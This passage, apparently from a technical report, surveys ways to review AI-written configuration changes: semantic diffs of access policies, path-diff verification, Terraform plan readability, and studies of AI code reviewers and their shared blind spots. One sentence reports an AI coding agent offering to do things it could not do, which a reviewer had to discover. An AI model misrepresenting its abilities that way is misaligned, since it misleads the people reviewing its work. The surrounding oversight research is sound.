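Another way to keep the two apart is to have one system write the change and another test it. Auge and colleagues developed Aether, which tests changes but doesn't write them, at Cisco and the telecom company Swisscom. Its GPT-4o agents read a description of the change's purpose, write a test plan and run the tests with conventional network tools.

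Aether detected all the errors in tests on invented changes and past incidents at a large internet provider, taking six to seven minutes. These headline figures don't include false alarms, so they don't show how often Aether would hold up a correct change. Its agents can still misinterpret the purpose of a change, but they don't carry over a misunderstanding from whoever wrote the change.

A team can check how strong its tests are, whoever wrote them, by breaking a correct configuration on purpose and running them again. At Acme, someone would add the asterisk after `acme-reports` in the correct policy. If the tests include only the report file and the invoice file, the broken policy will pass, which shows that the team needs a test with a bucket name closer to `acme-reports`.

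## Showing reviewers what a configuration does

A team can't write a test for every requirement, so people still have to compare many changes with the requests behind them. They usually read a text diff, which is a poor guide to behaviour. Some newer displays show the effects instead, such as which files a policy opens or which path traffic will take. All the evidence in this section concerns configuration, except for an interview study about the plans that AI agents write before they work on program code. The main experiment did not present its policies as AI-written.

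### An experiment with 41 readers

Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, a tool that states which requests an access policy allows. To test it, they recruited 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS and its access policies at about 3 out of 5. The participants played security auditors in two tasks, doing each one first with the policies in JSON, the text format AWS uses, and then again with the tool's summary.

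In the audit task, participants read a policy with several restrictive statements and one broad statement that opened every S3 bucket. They had to list everything the policy allowed and give an example of an allowed path outside a reports bucket. In the change task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The two versions looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer for both lists was "none".

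| Question | Correct with JSON | Correct with the summary | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: full scope | 25 (61.0%) | 41 (100%) | < 0.001 |
| Audit: example outside the reports bucket | 29 (70.7%) | 35 (85.4%) | 0.18 |
| Change: added paths | 18 (43.9%) | 39 (95.1%) | < 0.001 |
| Change: removed paths | 16 (39.0%) | 38 (92.7%) | < 0.001 |

The improvement on the outside example was not statistically significant. The other three were.

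### Misses and false alarms

In the change task, no access had been added or removed, so the participants' errors were false alarms. With JSON, 56% of them got the question about added access wrong, and 61% got the question about removed access wrong. With the summary, these rates fell to 5% and 7%. The paper's conclusion describes the gain on removed paths as better "fault detection", but the task contained no fault to detect. Someone who always answered "nothing changed" would have scored 100%, so the task doesn't show whether the summary helps people notice a real change.

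It does show that people often mistake new wording for new behaviour. This matters for AI-written changes because a model asked for a small edit may also reorganise the rest of a policy. A reviewer who can't tell whether the reorganisation is harmless must either ask about it or accept it on trust.

The audit task is closer to detecting errors, because the policy granted far too much access. Of the 41 participants, 16 failed to describe its full scope from the JSON, even though it contained the statement that granted access to every bucket, and none failed with the summary. Some of that gain may come from copying, since the summary states the scope outright. Participants also had to give an example, which required applying what they had read, and six still got it wrong with the summary. The reported p-value implies that ten people corrected a wrong example on the second attempt and four replaced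 a right one with a wrong one.

The audit was also easier than a real review. The researchers asked participants for a path outside the reports bucket, which told them that one existed. Participants had to work out what the policy allowed, whereas a reviewer must also judge whether that access was intended. The JSON contained every cue that participants needed, so *A* in the earlier formula was 100% with or without the tool. The tool improved *D*, the share of visible problems that readers notice.

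### How much of the gain came from practice

Participants always saw the JSON first because the summary would have revealed the answers. They then looked at each policy a second time, which could have improved their scores even without the tool.

Vatsa and colleagues estimated the effect of practice from the question about the outside example. Twelve participants got it wrong with JSON, and the number of correct answers rose by six the second time. They attributed that whole gain to practice, which implies that practice corrects half of all wrong answers. At that rate, practice alone would have produced 33 correct answers on full scope, 29.5 on added paths and 28.5 on removed paths, but participants gave 41, 39 and 38. Practice alone would explain those results only if it corrected at least 88% of the wrong answers to each question.

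The estimate is reasonable but rests on one question and 12 people. The net gain of six also doesn't show that ten wrong answers, or 83% of them, were corrected. If practice caused all ten corrections, and similar ones elsewhere without any new mistakes, it could explain most of the improvement. That seems unlikely, but the experiment can't rule it out. A stronger design would use two policies of similar difficulty and show half the participants the summary first.

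Average time fell from 147 to 108 seconds on the audit and from 186 to 106 on the change task, but practice could also explain much of this. Confidence on the change task rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. More confidence is useful if the summary is right, but the study did not test how people react to a wrong summary.

### How the tool produces a summary

PolicySummarizer first translates the policy into a logical formula. For any request *r*, the formula expresses the AWS rule for combining statements:

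$$\text{Allowed}(r) = \text{some Allow rule matches } r \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{some Deny rule matches } r)$$

The tool then turns the formula into a finite automaton, an abstract machine that reads text one character at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For the Acme policy, the automaton would check the letters of `acme-reports` in order, allow any characters until it reached a slash, and accept whatever followed. The full automaton covers every part of a request, but the tool keeps only the part that reads the resource.

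Next, the tool converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern in which `.*` stands for any run of characters. It removes the automaton's states one at a time and replaces each with a piece of the pattern that has the same effect. The result is exact but often unreadable. In one example, a musician shares songs from one folder and lyrics from another, and the pattern has more than 4,000 characters.

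A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then shortens the pattern. It reduced the musician's to one line that names the two folders. Because a model can make mistakes, the tool counts how many possible resource names the exact pattern *E* and the short pattern *S* have in common:

$$J = \frac{|E \cap S|}{|E \cup S|}$$

The score is the number of names that both patterns match divided by the number that at least one matches. Names can be any length, so for AWS policies the tool counts only those up to 100 characters. A score of 1 means the patterns agree on every name up to that length. The tool shows the short pattern if the score reaches the user's threshold, and the exact pattern otherwise.

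The researchers tried this on 546 AWS policies and kept the model's best of five attempts for each. The short pattern had the same effect as the exact one for 497 policies (91%), but for 27 the two had little or no overlap, which is the kind of failure the check is meant to reject.

Any score below 1 can hide a serious error. Suppose a policy allows access to `acme-reports/*` and `acme-reports-payroll/*`, but the short pattern leaves out the payroll bucket. The shorter bucket name leaves room for eight more characters before the length limit, so with 95 printable characters to choose from, it accounts for 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, times as many names. The score would differ from 1 only in the sixteenth decimal place, although the summary omits half of the buckets. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.0 for high-stakes reviews. A team using that threshold should also make sure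 the software compares exact counts, because a score this close to 1 could be rounded to 1 and pass.

### Explanations from a model alone

Asking a language model what a policy does would be simpler. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 587 AWS policies. A model explained each policy in plain English. In a fresh conversation, a model then rebuilt the policy from that explanation and explained the rebuilt version.

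The two explanations were very consistent, with 91% to 96% similarity for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests as the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%, depending on the model. The researchers also asked the models to predict the decisions on 20 specific requests per policy, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models predicted 59.1% to 67.9% correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

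A high similarity score doesn't prove that an explanation is right, since two explanations can contain the same mistake. Grok 3, a 2025 model, performed best, and current models may do better. Even so, a reviewer can't judge an explanation's accuracy from how well it reads. PolicySummarizer uses the model more safely, to reword a result that other software has calculated and can recheck.

### Semantic diffs

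A text diff shows which characters changed. A semantic diff shows which requests get a different answer, and it consists of two sets:

$$\text{Added} = \{r : \text{Allowed}_{\text{new}}(r) \wedge \neg\,\text{Allowed}_{\text{old}}(r)\}$$

$$\text{Removed} = \{r : \text{Allowed}_{\text{old}}(r) \wedge \neg\,\text{Allowed}_{\text{new}}(r)\}$$

If both sets are empty, the policies are equivalent. A solver that only passes or fails a change can determine whether they are equivalent, but PolicySummarizer also describes what each set contains.

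Suppose Acme's reporting job already has the correct policy for `acme-reports/*`, and an AI assistant rewrites it with the extra asterisk. The job loses nothing, so the Removed set is empty. The Added set is this pattern, in which `[^/]` stands for any character except a slash:

```
acme-reports[^/].*/.*
```

The change covers every file in any bucket whose name starts with `acme-reports` and has more characters after it. The reviewer can now see that the change does more than the request asked.

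In the original example, though, the job had no access beforehand, so the Added set would contain everything the new policy allows. The set's pattern, `acme-reports.*/.*`, is almost the same as the line the reviewer has already read. A semantic diff needs a useful baseline, so for a new policy the team can write the narrowest policy that satisfies the request and compare the AI's version with it.

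Neither pattern mentions payroll. Software would have to match the pattern against the buckets in the account to produce the last display in this table:

| Display | What the Acme reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Text diff | An added asterisk |
| Semantic diff from the correct policy | The job can also read any other bucket whose name begins with `acme-reports` |
| Semantic diff matched with existing buckets | The job can also read `acme-reports-payroll` |

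The reviewer needs to see both the list of existing buckets, which makes the danger concrete, and the pattern, which also covers buckets that someone creates later.

Vatsa and colleagues tested semantic diffs on pairs of original and altered policies. In 346 pairs, the altered policy allowed something new, and the model's short description of the new access was exact for 298. With a threshold of 1.0, reviewers would get the long, exact pattern for the other 48, about one in seven. A team should decide in advance how to handle these cases, because a reviewer who can't read the pattern may approve the change anyway.

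### Lists of who has access

Amazon took a different approach with IAM Access Analyzer, a service it launched in December 2019. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, explains that the service works out who has access rather than whether a policy is correct, which only the owner can say.

Two statements in the example policy allow requests from private networks A and B and from organisation o-2. A third denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation o-1. A reader has to combine all three to work out who has access. The service reduces them to three findings: access from network A, access from organisation o-2, and access from network B by organisation o-1.

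The algorithm starts with the broadest possible finding, "everyone", and uses a solver to check whether the policy allows any request that narrower findings would not cover. If it does, the algorithm keeps the finding. If not, it splits the finding into narrower ones and repeats the check. On 165 of the more complicated policies in use at AWS, this took less than half a second per finding, with one exception.

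The findings cover all the access that the policy allows, so a reviewer who considers every finding acceptable can accept the whole policy. They can also cover requests that the policy denies, such as one from organisation o-2 through network B, which fits the second finding. For a reviewer worried about excessive access, including too much is a safer error than leaving something out. A shortened pattern with a score just below 1 is not guaranteed to cover all the access that the policy allows.

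AWS now lets customers review public access and access from other accounts before a permission change takes effect. It also reports which users and roles inside an organisation can reach the organisation's important storage and databases. Acme's problem is internal, so the second feature applies, but it might reveal the problem only after the reporting job had gained access to the payroll files.

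### Asking about one example

Reviewers still have to interpret patterns and lists. A tool can instead show them one request that two versions of a configuration handle differently and let them choose the correct result. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, a prototype that does this for router settings.

Routers check many of their rules from top to bottom and apply the first one that matches. A correct new rule from a language model can therefore have the wrong effect if someone inserts it in the wrong place. Clarify compares the possible positions to find a route that the router would handle differently depending on where the rule goes, then asks the user whether the router should accept that route. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining positions, so five questions are enough to choose among the 21 possible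 positions for a rule that overlaps 20 existing ones.

Such overlaps are common. Among 11,088 access lists on a university network, 37.7% contained rules that specified opposite actions for the same traffic. The share was 18.6% excluding cases where one rule was just an exception to a broader one.

For Acme, the question would be "Should the reporting job be able to read `acme-reports-payroll/june.csv`?" The engineer who asked for the access could answer without knowing how AWS treats asterisks. Asking this kind of question might also help with the weakest result in the experiment with 41 readers, where some participants couldn't give an example of excessive access even with a summary in front of them.

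The software has to choose its example well. If a solver picked a file in the nonexistent bucket `acme-reports0`, the engineer might dismiss the question as a technicality. A single example can also fail to show other differences. Mondal and colleagues call their work a toy demonstration. The prototype handles only the top and bottom positions, and they did not test it with network operators.

### Path diffs in a large network

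Network engineers already review the effects of configuration changes, and their experience shows how a display of those effects can fail. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice at Alibaba Cloud, whose worldwide network has more than 1,000 routers. The engineers simulate the network with its current settings and with the planned ones. For all traffic seen in the past hour, they compute the path before and after the change, and group traffic that follows identical paths. They then read the path diff, a list of every group whose path would change.

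In one case, the engineers wanted to move some traffic away from a region, which we can call B, without affecting anything else. It took them four attempts over three weeks:

| Attempt | What the planned settings did | What the engineers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left the traffic on its old path | The path diff had 17 groups, none of them the intended move |
| 2 | Moved the traffic to a path that still passed through region B, and moved other traffic because of a typo | The other traffic, but not the wrong path |
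| 3 | Fixed the typo but still sent the traffic through region B | The wrong path |
| 4 | Worked as intended | No remaining errors |

On the second attempt, a path diff of 46 groups contained evidence of both errors. The engineers found the damage to other traffic but missed the error in the traffic they meant to move. Xu and colleagues attribute the miss to information overload.

Path diffs can list more than 10,000 groups, but an experienced engineer can check only tens of them a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 groups would take 200 working days, so engineers sometimes check a sample.

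Xu and colleagues note that omissions are harder to spot in a path diff than unwanted changes. An unwanted change appears in the list, but traffic that should have moved and didn't has no entry, so the engineer has to remember what ought to be there. Semantic diffs of access policies have the same weakness. If the model leaves out a requested rule that stops nurses from changing prescriptions, the Removed set will be empty, which looks reassuring.

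### Stating the expected difference

Xu and colleagues' solution is to have engineers write down the expected difference before anyone looks at the actual one. Their tool, Rela, then compares the two. In simplified form, the specification for the example would be:

```
traffic from A1 to D1 : now goes through A2 and A3
everything else       : stays the same
```

A1, A2, A3 and D1 are groups of routers. The first line catches omissions, because Rela reports any traffic that should have moved and didn't. The second catches side effects without requiring engineers to list the roughly one million other kinds of traffic. A conventional check that covers only the new network can't express "stays the same", because it doesn't include the old network for comparison.

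The researchers ran Rela on the failed attempts. On the first attempt, it reported 15 groups that had not moved as intended and 17 unexpected changes that turned out to be harmless, which the researchers then added to the specification as permitted. On the second, Rela reported the wrong path and the damage to other traffic separately, so one round of fixes could have dealt with both. Because this was a reconstruction by people who knew what had gone wrong, it doesn't show how well engineers would write specifications for a new change.

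The broader evaluation covered all the changes that Alibaba's technical committee had reviewed as complex and high-risk between June 2023 and January 2024. The paper gives their number only as "10s". Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of them, and 93% needed fewer than ten basic statements. It checked 80% within 20 minutes, on top of about 140 minutes for the simulations. A quarter of the changes also had aims other than traffic paths, and Rela doesn't check those aims.

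Half of these high-risk changes needed a single statement, that all traffic should stay on its existing paths, because engineers were reorganising settings and wanted no visible effect. The two policies in the policy experiment were also equivalent, so its change task is more realistic than it first appears. A display of effects is most useful for such changes, because the correct display is empty and a reviewer can treat any entry as a reason to stop.

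Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* uses a before-and-after comparison that a person has to judge. Auge and colleagues also use this comparison in Aether. Rela tracks paths but not the contents of packets, so it can't fully describe changes to tunnels or address translation. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that can, but it is considerably slower.

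### Terraform plans as something to read

A Terraform plan also shows the effects of a change. If a one-line edit would force Terraform to delete a database and create a new one, the plan shows the deletion, but the text diff doesn't. However, a plan lists changes to resources and doesn't work out what a policy allows, as in the Acme case.

The plan also covers only what Terraform manages. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) points out that Terraform's approach assumes all infrastructure is under its control. If someone at Acme created the payroll bucket by hand, Terraform has no record of it, and improving the plan's layout would not make the bucket appear.

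Long plans are hard to read even when they contain the relevant fact. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.14 Adds a New Concise Diff Format to Terraform Plans*, an earlier version printed every changed resource in full and marked the values that differed. Version 0.14 hides the unchanged parts and, as InfoQ (2021) reports, prints a count of what it hid.

Shorter plans can hide context that reviewers need. In a HashiCorp forum thread called *Concise diff makes it harder to understand the effect of this plan*, a user who manages AWS access policies complained that they often couldn't tell which statement a change belonged to, since a policy can have several statements with several actions each. A reviewer who sees an added asterisk can't judge its effect without knowing whether the statement allows or denies access.

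Some review platforms made policies even harder to read. A customer's request to Spacelift, *Better handling of IAM policy update (or any JSON)*, describes a plan view that showed a policy change only as one large block of JSON replaced by another. The platform could also cut off a very long plan, so reviewers had to download the full log. Spacelift has since marked the request as completed and was rolling out the fix gradually in September 2025. On a help page from the same month, Spacelift acknowledged that long, noisy plans made meaningful changes hard to find, and suggested that customers write their own scripts to filter the plans.

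No study here measured how thoroughly people read Terraform plans. The nearest evidence comes from *Waypoint* (2026), an interview study about the plans that AI coding agents write before they start work. Six participants described skimming these plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving on without reviewing them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code because the plan had already covered it. These are plans for writing programs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that adding a plan to a review can lead people to read less of the code, as well as help them read it.

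A team can make long Terraform plans easier to review by putting deletions and permission changes at the top and showing each changed policy statement in full with a semantic diff. Routine changes, such as new labels on hundreds of servers, can go in a collapsed list.

The reviewer can also use Rela's method without its software by writing down the expected effects before opening the plan. For Acme, the note might read "one policy added, nothing changed or destroyed, and the job can read one bucket". The reviewer can check the first two points against the plan's totals, but checking the third requires a semantic diff or a list of the buckets the policy grants access to.

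## Deciding whether to add an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer, a language model that reads a change and comments or votes on it, can help a person compare the change with its request. A team can show the AI's comments to a person who then decides, which is useful if the comments help that person notice more. It can also let the AI approve and reject changes alone, but then the AI's votes have to be right without anyone's help. All the evidence in this section is about program code, except one study of scripts that set up servers.

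### AI comments as help for a person

The main experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested whether AI comments help. The researchers planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and asked 29 professional developers to review them. Some reviews started with no comments, and others started with comments by GPT-4, which the developers could keep, edit or delete. The remaining reviews started with a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written but told the developers was AI-generated. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

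| | No AI comments | GPT-4's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that drew comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's comments led developers to report more issues but not more of the planted ones. The comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from them concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found few other planted issues. For example, GPT-4 missed a bug that made a program use base 8 instead of 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

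Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's additional findings averaged 1.6, so the AI mostly added minor points. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, but nothing suggested that AI comments save time. Even developers with the complete list had to check each comment against the code.

The experiment was too small to rule out that GPT-4's comments usefully helped reviewers find the planted issues. Its statistical model estimates that the comments left the odds of finding an issue unchanged, but the margin of error runs from half the odds to double. If half of reviewers would normally find an issue, between 33% and 67% might find it with the comments. "Severe" also means severe relative to the other planted issues, which were mostly maintenance problems such as duplicated code, and the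 two raters often disagreed.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and no one appears to have published a replication with a newer one. A stronger model would miss fewer faults, leaving fewer for the person to find. In the best case, developers given the complete list kept essentially every comment and so reported nearly every planted issue. But all those comments were correct, so this condition doesn't show whether people would reject a wrong one.

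The researchers recommend that people review a change before seeing the AI's comments. They didn't test that order, but it would keep the comments from influencing the first reading. At Acme, an AI might correctly point out that the new policy has no description. A reviewer who starts from that comment may fix the description and never think about the asterisk.

### What developers do with AI comments

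AI reviewers now commonly comment on code in public projects, but developers don't adopt most of the changes they suggest. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 suggested by people.

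The adoption rate does not measure how often the AI was right. Of the 383 rejected AI suggestions with replies that the researchers examined, 28.7% were wrong, but in another 24.0% the AI had found a real problem and the developer fixed it differently. Developers may also have ignored good suggestions because there were too many to read. AI comments averaged 29.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per line of code under review, compared with 4.1 for human comments. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment.

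Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported similar problems, with 53% citing AI comments that were too long or complicated and 39% citing too many comments.

People and AI reviewers also comment on different things. More than 95% of the AI comments in the GitHub conversations proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for AI-written code. Such questions often bring intent errors to light. For example, a reviewer who suspected nothing wrong with the Acme policy could still usefully ask why the pattern ends in an asterisk.

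An AI reviewer may be attractive because people go through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, which averages 1.76 rounds. Some of that extra discussion was with the AI that wrote the code. In one conversation, it offered to do things it couldn't do, and the reviewer had to discover this. Adding an AI reviewer would not remove the work of finding out what the first AI can't do.

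### AI reviewers that find known bugs

Before an AI reviewer can decide alone, it must first be able to find faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed in real projects. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 GitHub projects. In about half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the rest, the bug got through and someone fixed it later. The AI reviewer receives the project and the original change, without being told that the change contains a bug, and lists its findings with the most serious first. Three language models then judge whether any finding describes the known bug.

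The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of tasks, at an average cost of $2.97. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, found 47.7% overall.

These rates don't show how well Opus 5 would decide which changes to block, because the benchmark doesn't require that decision or count false alarms. It also gives the AI five chances to name the bug. With only its first comment counted, Opus 5 found 48.3% of the bugs people had caught and 36.2% of those they had missed.

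Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the half that people caught to 64.2% of the other half. They assume that people would have found the same bugs if they had seen the AI's comments, but the experiment with 29 developers gives reason to doubt this.

The AI reviewers' detection rate fell by up to 25.5% (apparently percentage points) on 800 tasks from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. Missing context explained part of the drop, but the AI reviewers also failed to recognise faults in code they had read. Across models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

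Configuration may be harder still, because many of its intent errors depend on things outside the diff. Yang and colleagues warn that results may differ for projects with a lot of configuration. They excluded human review comments on anything other than source code, so the benchmark contains little evidence about Terraform files or access policies.

### AI reviewers that accept or reject

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) comes closer to testing a gate, because its AI reviewers had to accept or reject each change and some of the changes were correct. The study used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers were three Claude models, each run at three levels of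 effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the original request and run code.

| Model | Effort | Hit rate (55 wrong patches) | False alarm rate (35 correct patches) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| | High | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | $0.023 |
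| | Medium | 40% | 9% | $0.027 |
| | High | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 36% | 20% | $0.004 |
| | High | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

The best setting, Opus at high effort, has a *d′* of about 1.7. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a similar hit rate but raised far more false alarms, so their *d′* was about 0.6. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that Opus reviews better than people. In the invented queue of 1,000 changes with 20 wrong ones, Opus would reject 11 of the wrong changes and 56 correct ones. The other 9 wrong changes would go through, so relying on Opus alone would cut the share of wrong changes from 2% of those submitted to about 1% of those accepted.

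The 6% false alarm rate is uncertain because it is only 2 of 35 patches. It also depends on labels that the researchers corrected after collecting the verdicts. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort rejected 45% of the wrong patches (27 of 60) and 17% of the correct ones (5 of 30). At those rates, it would wrongly reject about 163 changes in the invented queue.

The hit rate may also understate how well the AI reviewer detects wrong patches. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting them could be defensible. The request clearly required that behaviour for only six patches, and Opus at medium or high effort caught five of those.

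Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person reading the comments could have acted on them, but a gate that uses only the verdict would have let the patch through.

The study has a competing interest. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts an AI review gate in front of code changes, and Zhang is a member of the project. The finding that no setting makes a strong gate doesn't obviously favour the product. The analysis also relied heavily on AI. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, computed the statistics, drafted the paper and judged what each request required. Claude models coded what the reviews said, and no person checked the codes. This coding affects the explanations for the hit rates more than the hit rates themselves, although AI agents also helped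 to correct the labels.

### More effort or a different model

More effort helped every model in the Django study, but by different amounts. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium, for 27% more money. Haiku gained about as much from medium to high as from low to medium. At high effort, it cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium, but the study was too small to show whether these two setups are equally accurate.

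Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Raising the effort of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from low to maximum increased detection from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Asking for a more comprehensive list of findings cost much less and added almost six percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but it did little for Opus 5, which already wrote longer lists. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 added 24 points at about 2.4 times the cost, so a team that tested an AI reviewer six months ago should test again with a current model.

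### Rules that nobody wrote down

Even a better model can't check a change against a rule it has no information about. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug in each function. An AI reviewer checked each function five times without a specification.

Claude caught all the textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one page count, every time. In the second experiment, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude always caught three of these bugs and usually caught a fourth, but it never noticed that a function used the wrong formula for bond markets to estimate interest rates. It raised an unrelated concern about sorting and said the calculation was correct.

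The third experiment used four AI reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini caught the swap, and it did so in all five runs. Claude's review gave the swapped values as the official rule. Another function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and the four models missed it in all 20 runs.

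Tests written in advance caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. The experiments also involved published rules, which a model could have learned in training, while a company's own conventions are usually unpublished. If everyone at Acme knows that payroll files are off limits to reporting jobs but nobody has written it down, a model has no way to learn it.

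In the second experiment, the descriptions inside the functions accidentally stated the conventions at first, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the conventions to test what Claude knew by itself. This suggests that a team can help an AI reviewer by giving it the team's rules in writing.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Two models trained on much the same text may misunderstand a request in the same way. If one writes a configuration based on that misunderstanding, the other may judge it correct. In 94% of the GitHub conversations where an AI reviewed AI-written code, the reviewer was the agent that had written it.

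The chance that two reviewers both miss a fault depends on their separate miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the correlation *ρ* between their misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If the misses are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the chance that both reviewers miss an error is the product of their miss rates. The Django study allows a rough estimate of *ρ*. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, about 13 patches would have got past both, but 21 did, which gives a correlation of about 0.57. Some of the overlap may come from patches that were hard for any reviewer, or that weren't really wrong.

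Opus and Haiku come from the same company, so models from different companies might overlap less. The evidence that mixing companies helps is weak. Yang and colleagues compared three combined reviews by one OpenAI model with combined reviews from three different models, including one from Anthropic. The mixed group found slightly fewer bugs in its first five comments. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a model from another provider reviewed AI-written code in a test on 12 GitHub issues. In 40 completed runs, the review never changed whether the code passed hidden tests. The test was small, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show AI review is useless.

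Zietsman argues that using a different model as the reviewer reduces shared errors but doesn't supply the missing requirement. In one CRBugBench task, every model accepted a faulty condition because the change's description and a code comment both said it worked. A team should therefore give the AI reviewer the original request, not just the writer model's summary of what it did.

### AI review of infrastructure scripts

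In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, as reviewers of configuration scripts for Ansible and Puppet, which install and set up software on servers. People had labelled 430 scripts from GitHub and found poor security practices in 341 of them, such as passwords in plain text or downloads over unencrypted connections.

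GPT-4o found 42% of the problems and Gemini 51% with a general prompt to analyse the script as a security expert. GPT-4o found about 90% and Gemini about 66% with a guided prompt to identify the tool, list the security problems typical of it, and check the code and its comments for each one.

About nine-tenths of GPT-4o's improvement came from two easy-to-spot problems, passwords in plain text and comments such as "TODO" that reveal unfinished work. The guided prompt specifically mentioned comments. Results got worse for scripts that give administrator rights by default, the problem most like an overly broad policy. In the Ansible scripts, GPT-4o found one of five such cases with the guided prompt, down from two, and 14 of its 15 warnings about this problem were wrong. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the drop shows why a team should check results separately for each kind of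 error.

The study covers bad practices visible in the script, not intent errors, where a valid configuration does something other than what was asked. No one seems to have measured how often an AI reviewer notices intent errors.

### What an AI reviewer might add

The formula used for people, *H* = *A* × *D*, can also give a rough forecast for an AI reviewer. In the earlier example, the cue was visible for 60% of the 94 wrong Terraform files, and a person who read them all would catch about 28. An AI reviewer with the same information and the hit rate of Opus at high effort would flag 55% of the files with a visible cue. Together, the person and the AI would catch about 44 files if their misses were independent, about 36 if their misses had a correlation of 0.57, and about 31 if the AI caught everything the person did. These estimates assume that the AI's comments don't change how the person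 reads.

Neither would catch the 38 or so wrong files whose cue they can't see, so better information may help more than a second reviewer. In *Level Up!*, 32% of developers blamed wrong AI comments on missing unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% on code or documents outside the pull request. An AI reviewer with read-only access to Acme's account could list all buckets whose names begin with `acme-reports`, a search that a busy person might skip. If such searches made the cue available for 90% of the wrong files, the AI alone would flag about 47 of the 94.

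The AI reviewer should use a solver to work out what a policy allows, because models often predict access decisions wrongly. It can then compare the solver's answer with the request and ask the engineer whether the reporting job should be able to read `acme-reports-payroll`.

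## Dividing the work and testing it with planted errors

A team that has automated checks and human reviewers must decide which changes people should read, then find out how many errors the checks and reviewers catch together. No one appears to have measured this for AI-written configuration. The evidence in this section comes from program code and laboratory inspection tasks, so the worked example uses invented inputs that a team can replace with its own.

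### How many wrong changes get through

Suppose AI assistants write 1,000 changes that pass technical validation, and 100 of them are wrong. Semantic checks catch 60 of these and miss 40. People then read everything the checks let through. The number of wrong changes that ship, meaning that they reach the live system, depends on how many of the remaining 40 people catch:

| Hit rate on the remaining 40 | Caught by people | Shipped |
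|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 32 |
| 40% | 16 | 24 |
| 80% | 32 | 8 |

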